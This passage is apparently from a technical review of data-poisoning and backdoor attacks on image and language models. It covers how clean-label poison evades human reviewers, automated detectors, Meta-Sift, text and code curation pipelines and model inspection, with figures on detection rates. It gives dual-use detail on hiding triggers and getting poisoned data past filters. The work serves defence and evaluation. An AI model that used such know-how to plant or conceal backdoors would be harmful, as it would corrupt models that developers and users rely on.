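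The test may also have made false labels too easy to spot, because Zeng and colleagues assigned them at random. They argued that deliberately chosen false labels would be no harder to spot, since people judge one image at a time. But an attacker can choose which classes to confuse, and at 32×32 pixels, a cat labelled "dog" is surely harder to notice than a truck labelled "frog".

Other researchers could check some of this, since the labelling tool and the dataset poisoned with Narcissus can be downloaded from the project's code page, *Meta Sift*.

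### Other tests with people

#### Warped traffic signs

*WaNet* (2021) describes a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the whole picture. To test how visible the warping was, the researchers took 25 pictures of traffic signs, added a warped copy of each and asked 40 people which of the 50 pictures were genuine. The participants had first learned how the attack works. The researchers repeated the test with older triggers, collecting 2,000 answers for each.

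People gave wrong answers 28% of the time for the warped signs, four times the highest error rate for any of the older triggers. With the older triggers, they judged at least about 93% of the pictures correctly. They did this without labels to help them, which is good evidence that trained reviewers can find a visible trigger.

On the warped pictures alone, 38.6% of the answers were wrong. Since half of the pictures were warped, the error rate on the genuine ones must have been about 17.4%. Participants caught 61% of the warped pictures, in one case because a round sign wasn't quite round, and they flagged warped pictures 3.5 times as often as genuine ones. They therefore did better than the researchers suggest in describing 38.6% as not far from the 50% expected from guessing. However, each genuine picture was in the same set as its warped copy, and someone who reviews a dataset usually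 has no original for comparison.

The participants also wrongly flagged more genuine pictures when the trigger was harder to see. Zeng and colleagues' 9.13% is an overall false positive rate, and the calculation above assumes that it also holds for correctly labelled poison. If the true rate for such attacks was 5%, about 24% of the flagged images would be poisoned instead of 15%. If it was 14%, the flags would be worthless, because the labellers would have flagged clean and poisoned images equally often. The WaNet result suggests that the true rate is more likely to be above 9.13% than below it.

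#### Comparing a picture with its original

*Megatron* (2024), which presents an attack on a newer type of image network called a vision transformer, tested whether people could spot the poisoned images. Volunteers saw an original picture beside its poisoned version, in random order, and had to say which was malicious. This gave them more help than a dataset reviewer would have. For about half of the pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

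That result is weaker than it sounds. If everyone had guessed, about half of the pictures would have scored below 50%, so it fits guessing on the typical picture. But people may still have easily recognised some of the others. The volunteers also rated how similar the two versions looked, from 1 to 5, and more than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9.

#### The 2026 test on larger pictures

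The most recent test comes from *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026). Developers with few training images sometimes use an image generator to make more, and this attack hides a trigger in the generated images while keeping their labels correct. The researchers told 20 participants what triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked them to pick the poisoned image in each group. The test used 200 groups from each of three datasets.

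The participants did no better than chance at finding the poisoned images, even though they had been warned and knew that every group contained exactly one. Someone who guesses will be wrong 80% of the time, and the participants were wrong 80.78% of the time on CIFAR-10 images, 80.43% on ImageNet images and 79.45% on pictures of cars.

This partly answers the question that Zeng and colleagues left open about resolution. The ImageNet and car pictures were much larger than those from CIFAR-10, and the extra detail didn't help. But the poisoned pictures came from a generator, so people may have mistaken traces of the trigger for the generator's ordinary flaws. An attacker who alters a real photograph wouldn't have this advantage. The attacker in this study also controls the generator and poisons 20% of its output, far more than an outsider can do to a public dataset.

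#### Scaled images

The closest evidence on image-scaling attacks comes from a 2020 study by Quiring, Klein and colleagues. At high scaling ratios, volunteers missed most of the altered pictures made for vulnerable software. Those pictures were meant to fool models that were already trained, but a reviewer of training data would face the same task. Quiring and Rieck relied on example pictures to judge how visible their hidden black square was.

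#### Who ran the tests

The WaNet, Megatron and 2026 attack papers each tested people on an attack the paper itself introduced, aiming to show that people couldn't see it. Zeng and colleagues were presenting an automatic alternative to human review. In every case, the paper's argument was stronger if reviewers failed, so independent tests would be more convincing.

But the tests also gave participants some advantages. They knew what they were looking for, and between 10% and 50% of the pictures were poisoned. Someone checking a real dataset will rarely, if ever, see a poisoned picture, so they have less reason to keep looking carefully.

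### Why people pass correctly labelled poison

#### The label is right

A labeller asked whether a poisoned picture of a bird shows a bird will correctly say yes, and attackers design their poison to pass this check. In the Narcissus paper, Zeng and colleagues say poisoned images must appear correctly labelled to get past human inspection. Turner and colleagues reached the same conclusion by considering automatic filters. Poisoned images tend to be unusual, so a good filter will probably pick them out and send them to a person. That person will remove an image if its label is obviously wrong, but may well overrule the filter if the label is right.

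Reviewers can instead ask whether someone has altered the picture, but this is much harder to answer because unaltered photographs also contain noise, compression marks and odd colours. The 48 labellers had to judge the label and look for alterations at the same time, and the label was easier to judge.

#### The change is too small to notice

Many clean-label attacks change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, about 6% of its range. A network can react strongly because it adds up thousands of these small changes, and the attacker makes them all push in the same direction.

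As a simplified example, suppose a network multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the total by 16 × 3,072 = 49,152 by adding 16 to every value with a positive weight and subtracting 16 from the rest. Changing each value by 16 in a random direction would typically move the total by only about 16 × √3,072 ≈ 887, because most of the changes would cancel out. The first pattern has about 55 times the effect of the second, but both may look like the same faint noise to a person.

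An attacker can also check the pictures before publishing them and discard any with visible damage, such as a sign that is no longer round. Qiu (2022) argues in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* that an attacker who uses an overlay probably has to inspect the results by eye, because simple measures of distance between two images don't guarantee that they look alike.

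#### The reviewer sees a different picture

In an image-scaling attack, the reviewer opens the full-size file while the network trains on a smaller version with different content. Zooming in doesn't help, since it only shows the full-size file in more detail. A small preview may not reveal the hidden image either, because the preview program may use a safer scaling algorithm than the training software.

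The image can also change between review and training, as in split-view poisoning. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would then have approved a different file from the one used for training.

#### One sample doesn't show the harm

With feature collision, the harm lies in how a particular network represents the picture, which a reviewer can't see by looking at it.

Some attacks, such as gradient matching, depend on the combined effect of many samples, so a reviewer who fully understood one picture still wouldn't detect them. Similarly, each of the nearly identical birthday cake pictures in CC3M was harmless by itself, and only someone who noticed the repetition would have had reason to worry.

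The effect of poisoned examples can depend on the rest of the training set. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes attempts to give a language model a bias through fine-tuning, such as a favourable view of Catholicism. Poisoned answers to open-ended requests like "tell me a story" worked well, while poisoned answers to sums and factual questions succeeded much less often. But when half the training set was poisoned open-ended answers and the other half was clean data, the attack had no effect. It worked when the researchers replaced the clean half with poisoned answers to sums and factual questions.

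The answers to sums and factual questions therefore contributed to the attack, even though they did little by themselves. A reviewer who read one would probably find nothing wrong with it. To estimate its danger, the reviewer would need to know what else was in the training set.

### When poison is rare

The tests used far more poison than most attackers could place in a large public dataset. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a reviewer who looks at random images will see a poisoned one about once in every 10,000. If r is the poison rate and d is the share of poisoned images that the reviewer recognises, the chance of flagging no poisoned image in n inspections is (1 − rd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of flagging at least one:

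n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − rd) ≈ 3/(rd)

With r = 0.0001 and d = 0.14, n is about 214,000 inspections. At a false positive rate of 9.13%, those inspections would also produce about 19,500 false alarms. The table compares this with the results for other detection rates. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has tested whether the rates measured in small experiments hold when poison is this rare.

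| Kind of poison and source of the rates | Share of poison flagged | Share of clean images flagged | Inspections needed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 30,000 | 0 |
| False label only (Zeng and colleagues) | 91.67% | 9.13% | 32,700 | 3,000 |
| Warped signs (*WaNet*) | 61.4% | 17.4% | 48,800 | 8,500 |
| Altered image only (Zeng and colleagues) | 14% | 9.13% | 214,000 | 19,500 |

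At five seconds per image, 214,000 inspections would take about 300 hours, which a large developer could easily afford. The main obstacle is that reviewers would end up with about three poisoned images among 19,500 clean ones and no good way to tell them apart.

False labels also produce about a thousand false alarms for each poisoned image in this calculation, but these alarms are much easier to deal with. A second reviewer can quickly confirm that a frog labelled "bird" is mislabelled, but can't tell whether a slightly grainy picture of a bird has been poisoned. Many of the other images flagged for false labels would have honest labelling mistakes, and correcting those improves the dataset anyway.

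If reviewers found three of the 40,000 poisoned images in a dataset the size of LAION-400M, almost all of the others would remain. The find would help only if reviewers could confirm that the three images were poisoned and use them to search for the rest. The real detection rate would probably be lower, since a reviewer spending five seconds on each image would see one poisoned image in about 14 hours of work.

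Reviewers might do better by comparing how many pictures they flag in each class. In the ImageNet attacks that poisoned about half of one class, a class of 1,200 pictures would contain about 600 poisoned ones. At the rates Zeng and colleagues measured, a labeller would flag about 139 pictures in that class and about 110 in a clean class of the same size. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. However, people probably flag more pictures in some clean classes than in others because the objects are harder to recognise, so a high count would only be a reason to look further.

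### Where human review works

Human review is effective against false labels because a reviewer who sees a mislabeled sample can remove it. Attacks with false labels, such as the one with three mismatched pairs in CC3M, often need the fewest resources. Attackers who expect a thorough review have to use methods that need more images, more computation or more knowledge of the victim's network instead.

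Majority voting, the usual method for improving labels, catches more of the falsely labelled poison than a single labeller does, but less of the correctly labelled poison. Suppose three labellers check each image, they make their mistakes independently, and the developer removes images that at least two of them flag. If one labeller detects a fraction p of the poison, the majority catches 3p²(1 − p) + p³ of it. For falsely labelled poison, with p = 0.9167, this is 98%, and the same formula lowers the false positive rate from 9.13% to about 2.3%. For correctly labelled poison, with p = 0.14, the majority catches only 5%.

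Software can also choose which images people check. At the error rates Zeng and colleagues measured, a labeller who checked the 300 worst-fitting images in Turner and colleagues' test would flag about 18 of the 20 poisoned images, along with 26 clean ones.

People can also help examine a trained model. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), 15 participants with a background in computer science tried to tell poisoned models from clean ones, using an interactive tool that helped them construct possible triggers. They worked in three groups of five. The tool was much more helpful when it used denoised smoothing, a technique that makes a network less sensitive to small random changes. Cropping patches at random failed to find effective triggers, so the participants' choices seem to have mattered. The groups were very small, though, and finding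 a backdoor in a model doesn't identify the training images that caused it.

For image-scaling attacks, the most useful aid would be a screen that shows each picture at full size next to the version the network will receive. The reviewer could then compare the two instead of judging whether one looks suspicious. The small version has to be made with the same software and settings used to scale the training images, so a developer can set up this check more easily than the maintainer of a public dataset.

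## What automated checks catch and what they miss

Software can find poisoned images that look normal to people because it can also examine how a trained network responds to them. But each kind of check depends on poisoning leaving a particular trace, such as unusual features or an unusually low training loss. Poisoned images with correct labels often don't leave that trace, and a check that stops one attack may do nothing against another.

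### Outliers in feature space

Many detectors train a network on the suspect dataset and then compare the features of images with the same label. After a BadNets attack, the images labelled "bird" might include both birds and trucks with a patch. The network recognises the birds by their beaks and feathers and the trucks by the patch, so the two groups tend to have different features.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. It scores each image x by its distance from the class average in that direction:

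s(x) = ((f(x) − μ) · v)²

Here f gives the features, μ is their average for the class, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The developer removes the images with the highest scores.

Suppose nine clean images are at 0 along some direction and a poisoned one is at 10. The average is 1, so each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 81. Suppose instead that the poisoned image is at 1, and the clean images vary between −3 and 3 in another direction because some birds are flying and others are perched. The method scores these images by posture, so it removes the most extreme clean images and may give the poisoned one a score near 0.

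Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. This assumes that the poisoned images form a group of their own and are outnumbered. The second assumption depends on the size of the class, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out. If a class makes up a share q of the dataset and an attacker adds falsely labelled images amounting to a share p, the poisoned share of the class is

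p / (q + p)

With p at 1%, poisoned images make up 9% of a class that was a tenth of the dataset, but 91% of a class that was a thousandth. In the second case, the clean images would be the smaller group. A clean class can also contain two natural groups. In the same study, clustering raised false alarms on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 in some runs, but never on a set of 4,708 chest X-rays.

Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. This suits feature collision, which places poisoned images among images of another class, but not MetaPoison, which doesn't have to place them there. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls Deep k-NN an influential response to clean-label poisoning, but says that such poison can lie close enough to ordinary data to defeat simple label checks and spectral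 filters.

#### When the features don't change

These checks work less well when a developer downloads a network and trains only its last layers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, tested this with two dirty-label attacks, BadNets and a blended trigger, each poisoning 20% of one CIFAR-10 class. Activation clustering caught 72% of the BadNets images but none of the blended ones. Spectral signatures caught 50% of the BadNets images and 64% of the blended ones, but also flagged about 37% of the clean images.

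SPECTRE, a later method that corrects for the normal variation within a class, did worse than random selection, flagging 22% of the BadNets images and 38% of the clean ones. The network's features separated poisoned images from clean ones when the researchers trained the whole network, but not when they trained only the last layers, because the earlier layers hadn't learned to respond to the trigger.

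### Unusual training loss

A false label usually causes a high loss because the picture doesn't match it, which is why so many of the 300 worst-fitting images in Turner and colleagues' test were poisoned. But networks often learn a simple backdoor trigger faster than they learn to recognise birds, so the loss on poisoned images can instead fall unusually early. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, collects the images with the lowest early loss and trains the model to unlearn them.

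When poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, there is no false label to raise their loss. Their trigger may still lower it, but clean pictures that are easy to recognise also have a low loss, so the poisoned ones don't necessarily stand out.

How quickly a network learns a trigger also depends on how the developer trains it. In tests by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, networks trained from scratch learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. When only the last layers were trainable, they learned BadNets images at about the same pace as clean ones, and blended images more slowly. On a dataset of traffic signs, anti-backdoor learning picked out 1,960 images, 5% of the training set, as the most suspicious, but none of them was poisoned in either attack.

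### Influence on the model

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example were missing from its training set, without actually retraining it. Self-influence applies this to the loss on the example itself:

I(x) ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on x, and H describes how steeply the training loss curves around the model's parameters. A single picture of a truck labelled "bird" has a high self-influence because no other example in the dataset trains the model to give that answer. A picture with a trigger may have a low self-influence if 499 others have the same trigger and label, since removing one would have little effect. A developer therefore has to guess whether to distrust high values or low ones.

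Self-influence may miss correctly labelled poison. A slightly altered image of a frog still resembles other frog images, and in gradient matching the harm comes from the combined effect of hundreds of images. Self-influence also takes a lot of computation. For the 50,000 small images of CIFAR-10, training the network and calculating the values took about seven hours on one graphics card.

### Picking the images that look cleanest

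A developer who needs a clean reference set only has to find a few hundred clean images, which is easier than finding all the poison. Zeng et al.'s *Meta Sift* tested whether existing methods could do this. Each method chose the 100 least suspicious images from every CIFAR-10 class. The table shows the average number of clean images among the 100 chosen from the attacked class, dogs, for four attacks.

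| Method | Narcissus | Feature collision | Cats labelled "dog" | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 90% | 90% | 83% | 67% |
| Closest to the average picture of the class | 90% | 90% | 92% | 63% |
| Closest to a typical picture reconstructed from the model | 0% | 73% | 93% | 62% |
| Lowest spectral scores | 94% | 87% | 83% | 76% |
| Highest early loss | 82% | 92% | 69% | 67% |
| Highest self-influence | 88% | 92% | 72% | 70% |

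Against the Narcissus attack, one method selected 100 poisoned dog images. The method uses the trained network to reconstruct a typical dog, then selects the images closest to that reconstruction. The Narcissus trigger imitates the typical dog features the network has learned, so the reconstruction probably contained the trigger.

Spectral scores gave the best result against Narcissus, catching 94% of the poisoned images, but did slightly worse than random choice against feature collision.

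The loss method can fail when an attack doesn't leave the trace it is designed to detect. It treats images with a low early loss as suspect because backdoor images often have one, so it tends to select images with false labels as clean. When Zeng and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-10 images random false labels, about 90% of the images it selected were mislabelled. Self-influence, however, selected a completely clean set against the label-consistent backdoor. A developer who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which result to expect.

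### How poison spoils a reference set

A detector learns what clean data looks like from reference images. If one of them has the trigger, the detector can learn to treat the trigger as normal. Zeng and colleagues measured how a few poisoned reference images affect five defences.

| Defence and measure | Poisoned reference images | With a clean set | With the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poison caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.11% |
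| MNTD: score for recognising poisoned models (50 is guessing) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9 | 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repairing the model | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repairing the model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training with false labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

None of the methods in the previous table could reliably supply a set clean enough for the frequency detector, which looks for fine patterns that natural photographs lack.

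The study's summary slightly overstates the result by saying that these defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1%, and the MW-Net test used 20%.

The 3.11% also seems to be a particularly bad case. In another test, the researchers picked the detector's 100 reference images at random from data that was 5% poisoned, so nearly every set would have contained several poisoned images. The detector still caught 45% of the BadNets poison. Across five attacks, its catch rate ranged from 0.2% to 53%, which is too low to rely on.

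### How Meta-Sift divides the data

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose instead, doesn't score images one by one. It tries to divide the dataset into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. They write this as two nested problems:

choose B to maximise Σ L(x, y, θ*(B)) over the images outside B

where θ*(B) minimises the training loss on the images in B

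B must contain at least half of the data and the same number of images from each class. A model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, so the division with the highest loss should put the clean images in B and the poison outside it.

Suppose two of ten images are poisoned, and two images must stay outside B. A model that has trained on similar images has a loss of 0.2 on each clean image it hasn't seen. Its loss on a poisoned image is 3 if B contains no poison, and 1 if B contains the other poisoned image. Leaving out both poisoned images gives a total loss of 6, leaving out one gives 1.2, and leaving out none gives 0.4. The method picks the division with the highest total, so it leaves out both poisoned images. But if a model trained on clean images also had a loss of 0.2 on the poisoned ones, every division would give 0.4 and the method couldn't identify the poisoned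 images.

Trying every possible division would take far too long. Meta-Sift therefore gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from the image's loss. After one ordinary warm-up pass through the data, it adjusts this network and the classifier in turn during a single further pass. It repeats the process five times from different starting points, applies random crops, rotations and blurring to the images, and averages the weights. It then selects the highest-weighted images in each class.

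#### The claim of 100% precision

In tests with twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images each time, and all of them were clean. It also selected only clean images in every reported test on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The frequency detector caught 88.5% of the BadNets poison when it used the selected images as a reference set, and 89.3% when it used a set known to be clean.

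Meta-Sift took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, roughly a fiftieth as long as self-influence. Two of the five methods it was compared with were faster, at 10 and 210 seconds, although the paper calls Meta-Sift orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as it selects more images. On traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the poison consisted of false labels. Against the Narcissus attack, it remained highly precise only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too few to train a good model. Meta-Sift also assumes that poison is a minority in every class, but some ImageNet attacks alter about half the images in a class.

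Meta-Sift's success against Narcissus is hard to explain by high loss. The attacker designs the trigger to lower the loss on the chosen class, so a model trained on clean dog images should have low loss on the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues altered poisoned images further to lower their loss on a clean model, and Meta-Sift still selected 1,000 clean images. It also withstood a second attack meant to raise the weights of the poisoned images directly. The method may therefore depend on something other than high loss, which makes it harder to predict what it would miss.

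### Removing poison instead of selecting clean images

Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that Meta-Sift ranked as least likely to be clean, instead of keeping those it ranked highest. In tests with three targeted attacks, the discarded images included between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. A random choice would have included about 10. Most of the poison remained, but this doesn't contradict the claim of 100% precision, because the images that Meta-Sift ranks highest can all be clean even if it can't separate poisoned images from unusual clean ones at the bottom of the list.

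The amount of data a filter discards can be a misleading sign of how much poison it catches. EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Against gradient matching, it removed about 40% of the training set, and removing that many images at random would have caught about 200 of the 500 poisoned ones. EPIC caught fewer than 60.

In these tests, the counts of poisoned images removed are better evidence of what each detector can find than the attack success rates, which are harder to interpret. In one setting, Meta-Sift removed only 24 of the 500 gradient-matching images, yet the success rate fell from 75% to 20%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.9% to 89.1%, although the developer lost only 2% of the data. SAGE, the researchers' own method, caused a similar fall in accuracy. Some difference in how the networks were trained probably contributed to these results.

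Accuracy stayed much steadier in the tests on clean-label backdoors. The next table shows the attack success rate after each defence, with 10% of one CIFAR-10 class poisoned. The last three attacks are Nguyen and colleagues' versions, which put an ordinary trigger on unusual images.

| Defence | Narcissus | BadNets patch | Blended | SIG | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
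| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated the Narcissus attack but had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE, which compares responses in every layer of the network, largely stopped all four attacks but discarded so much data that the model became nearly useless.

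SAGE had the most even results. Its reference set contained only 22 CIFAR-10 images, 20 confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned. It calculates how similar each training image is to these 22 and removes the image if the poisoned ones account for at least half of the total weight. Although SAGE could compare images with confirmed poison, 46% of the blended attacks still succeeded.

### Filters for text and code

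Language model developers rely on curation pipelines, sequences of automatic filters that turn crawled data into training sets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues tested several public pipelines on the output of three anti-AI tools: Poison Fountain, which serves false text and faulty code, and the crawler traps Nepenthes and Iocaine.

The researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl's releases from the first half of 2026. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a trap that a blogger had built, and only 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers checked the stored pages because an address in the index doesn't prove that the crawler received the generated text.

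#### Code that passes although it is wrong

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had three people check a sample of 322. Of the code samples, 66.5% were defective because they called functions that don't exist, misused real ones or contained faulty logic. One program was valid Swift but had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value it should have saved.

StarCoder2's pipeline for preparing training code accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary source code from GitHub. Of the checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The filters examine features such as syntax and structure, which are nearly always valid in Poison Fountain's code.

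These figures apply only if someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers get their data. A crawler that finds the code on a web page wouldn't add it to this pipeline.

#### Text that fails for other reasons

The share of Poison Fountain's text that survived depended on the pipeline.

| Source of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
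| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM-baseline's 0.1% pass rate for Poison Fountain text is weak evidence of detection, because the pipeline rejected almost everything, including nearly 99% of the documents that had already passed FineWeb's filters. When Zhang and colleagues ran its quality classifier separately, the classifier approved 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text and only 11.2% of genuine English web pages. Most of the Poison Fountain text reads like technical documentation, and many of the rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which rejected genuine documentation even more often. The comparison with unfiltered pages also favours Poison Fountain, because only 28.1% of those pages were in English.

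Trivial formatting can affect whether a page passes the filters. The researchers rebuilt the blogger's trap with their own generated text, and FineWeb's pipeline accepted 91.9% of its pages. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the pipeline accepted 16.4%.

The study also tested the pipelines on text and code from three published attacks that are known to work on models. The acceptance rates for poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. But the study didn't train a model on any output from Poison Fountain or the crawler traps, so it doesn't show that this material harms models.

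A stricter pipeline could check whether the functions in a program exist, run the program, and look up factual claims. This takes far more work than counting symbols, and language models aren't yet a good substitute. When the researchers compared six models' judgements with people's, agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three human checkers scored 0.92 with each other. Trained reviewers who take the time to read a program can agree on whether it is wrong, even though people had trouble finding altered pixels.

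### Training that limits what each sample can do

A developer can also limit the effect of poison without detecting it. In one method, the software divides the training data into k separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. A fixed rule, such as a calculation on the file's contents, assigns each sample to a group, so adding one sample doesn't move any others.

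Each added sample can then affect only one model and change only one vote. If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, an attacker who adds r samples can't change the result as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2r

The factor of 2 is there because a changed vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up.

For example, suppose 100 models vote on a road sign. Seventy output "stop", 20 output "speed limit" and ten output other labels. If 24 poisoned samples each turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, "stop" still wins by 46 to 44. A 25th would produce a tie. The guarantee therefore covers up to 24 added samples, whether their labels are true or false and however the attacker designed them. Replacing an existing sample can count as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different group.

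However, each model trains on only a small part of the data. Even if all k models agree, the guarantee covers fewer than k/2 poisoned samples. To cover the 500 poisoned images used in many CIFAR-10 experiments, a developer would need more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 images. To cover 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 images, the developer would need more than 80,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 images. Models trained on so little data would perform poorly and often disagree, which weakens the guarantee further.

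The method is more practical against very small attacks. Seven models that all agree would withstand the three poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis added to CC3M, and each could still train on more than 400,000 pairs. Withstanding the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take more than 500 language models.

Training all the models may take little more computation than training one on the full dataset, since each is trained on only its own share. But the developer has to store all of them and run every one for each answer. The guarantee fails if all the models start from the same downloaded network and it is poisoned, because one attack can then affect every vote.

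### Inspecting the finished model

Companies that download a model often can't examine its training data. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied ways to find backdoors in finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, and it works best on small models when the inspector has other models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the parameters is too small to stand out.

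Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. A common version for images looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign most clean pictures to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If the patch has to cover a quarter of the picture for nine classes but only a few pixels for the tenth, the tenth is suspicious. Reese and colleagues consider this approach arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computation. Methods that worked on images also needed considerable changes before they worked on text.

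Large language models are much harder to inspect because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. According to Reese and colleagues, this makes the traditional methods computationally infeasible.

Someone who controls the training can also hide the backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested ten models trained to make poisoned and clean images look alike internally. An existing detector found none of the backdoors, and an improved version found 40%. Someone who only contributes images to a public dataset can't train the victim's model this way, so the test is more relevant to downloaded models.

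Trigger inversion can't find targeted poisoning of the kind in *Poison Frogs*, because there is no trigger to reconstruct. It can also flag a model that nobody has attacked. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a deliberate trigger. Finding such a shortcut is useful, but it doesn't tell the developer whether the training data was poisoned.

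Removing a backdoor is difficult even when inspectors find a real one. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. Further training can weaken a backdoor, but the developer can't be sure that nothing remains. Retraining without the poisoned samples is safer if the training data is still available and someone can identify those samples.

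### Recording where the data came from

Provenance records help with that last problem. They list each sample's source, its collection date and what has happened to it since. If a website turns out to have served poisoned data, the developer can remove everything collected from that site, including samples that no detector would flag, and identify the models trained on that data.

Crawl records let Zhang and colleagues trace the one page they found in FineWeb to the Nepenthes maze. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. They also relied on crawl records for Poison Fountain, because it generates new text for every request and searching for copies of known poison wouldn't work. They suggest that developers also watch for online posts in which people disclose the addresses of such tools.

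A list of those addresses will be incomplete, because Poison Fountain's output can appear on any website whose owner forwards crawlers' requests to it. Removing whole sites can also discard a lot of good data, especially if the poison is in comments on other people's pages.

Collecting the records takes relatively little work when a dataset is new, but reconstructing them later may be impossible if the original pages have changed or disappeared. The records are also useful only after someone has discovered the poison. Like a matching hash, a record can't show whether a sample was already poisoned when the developer collected it.
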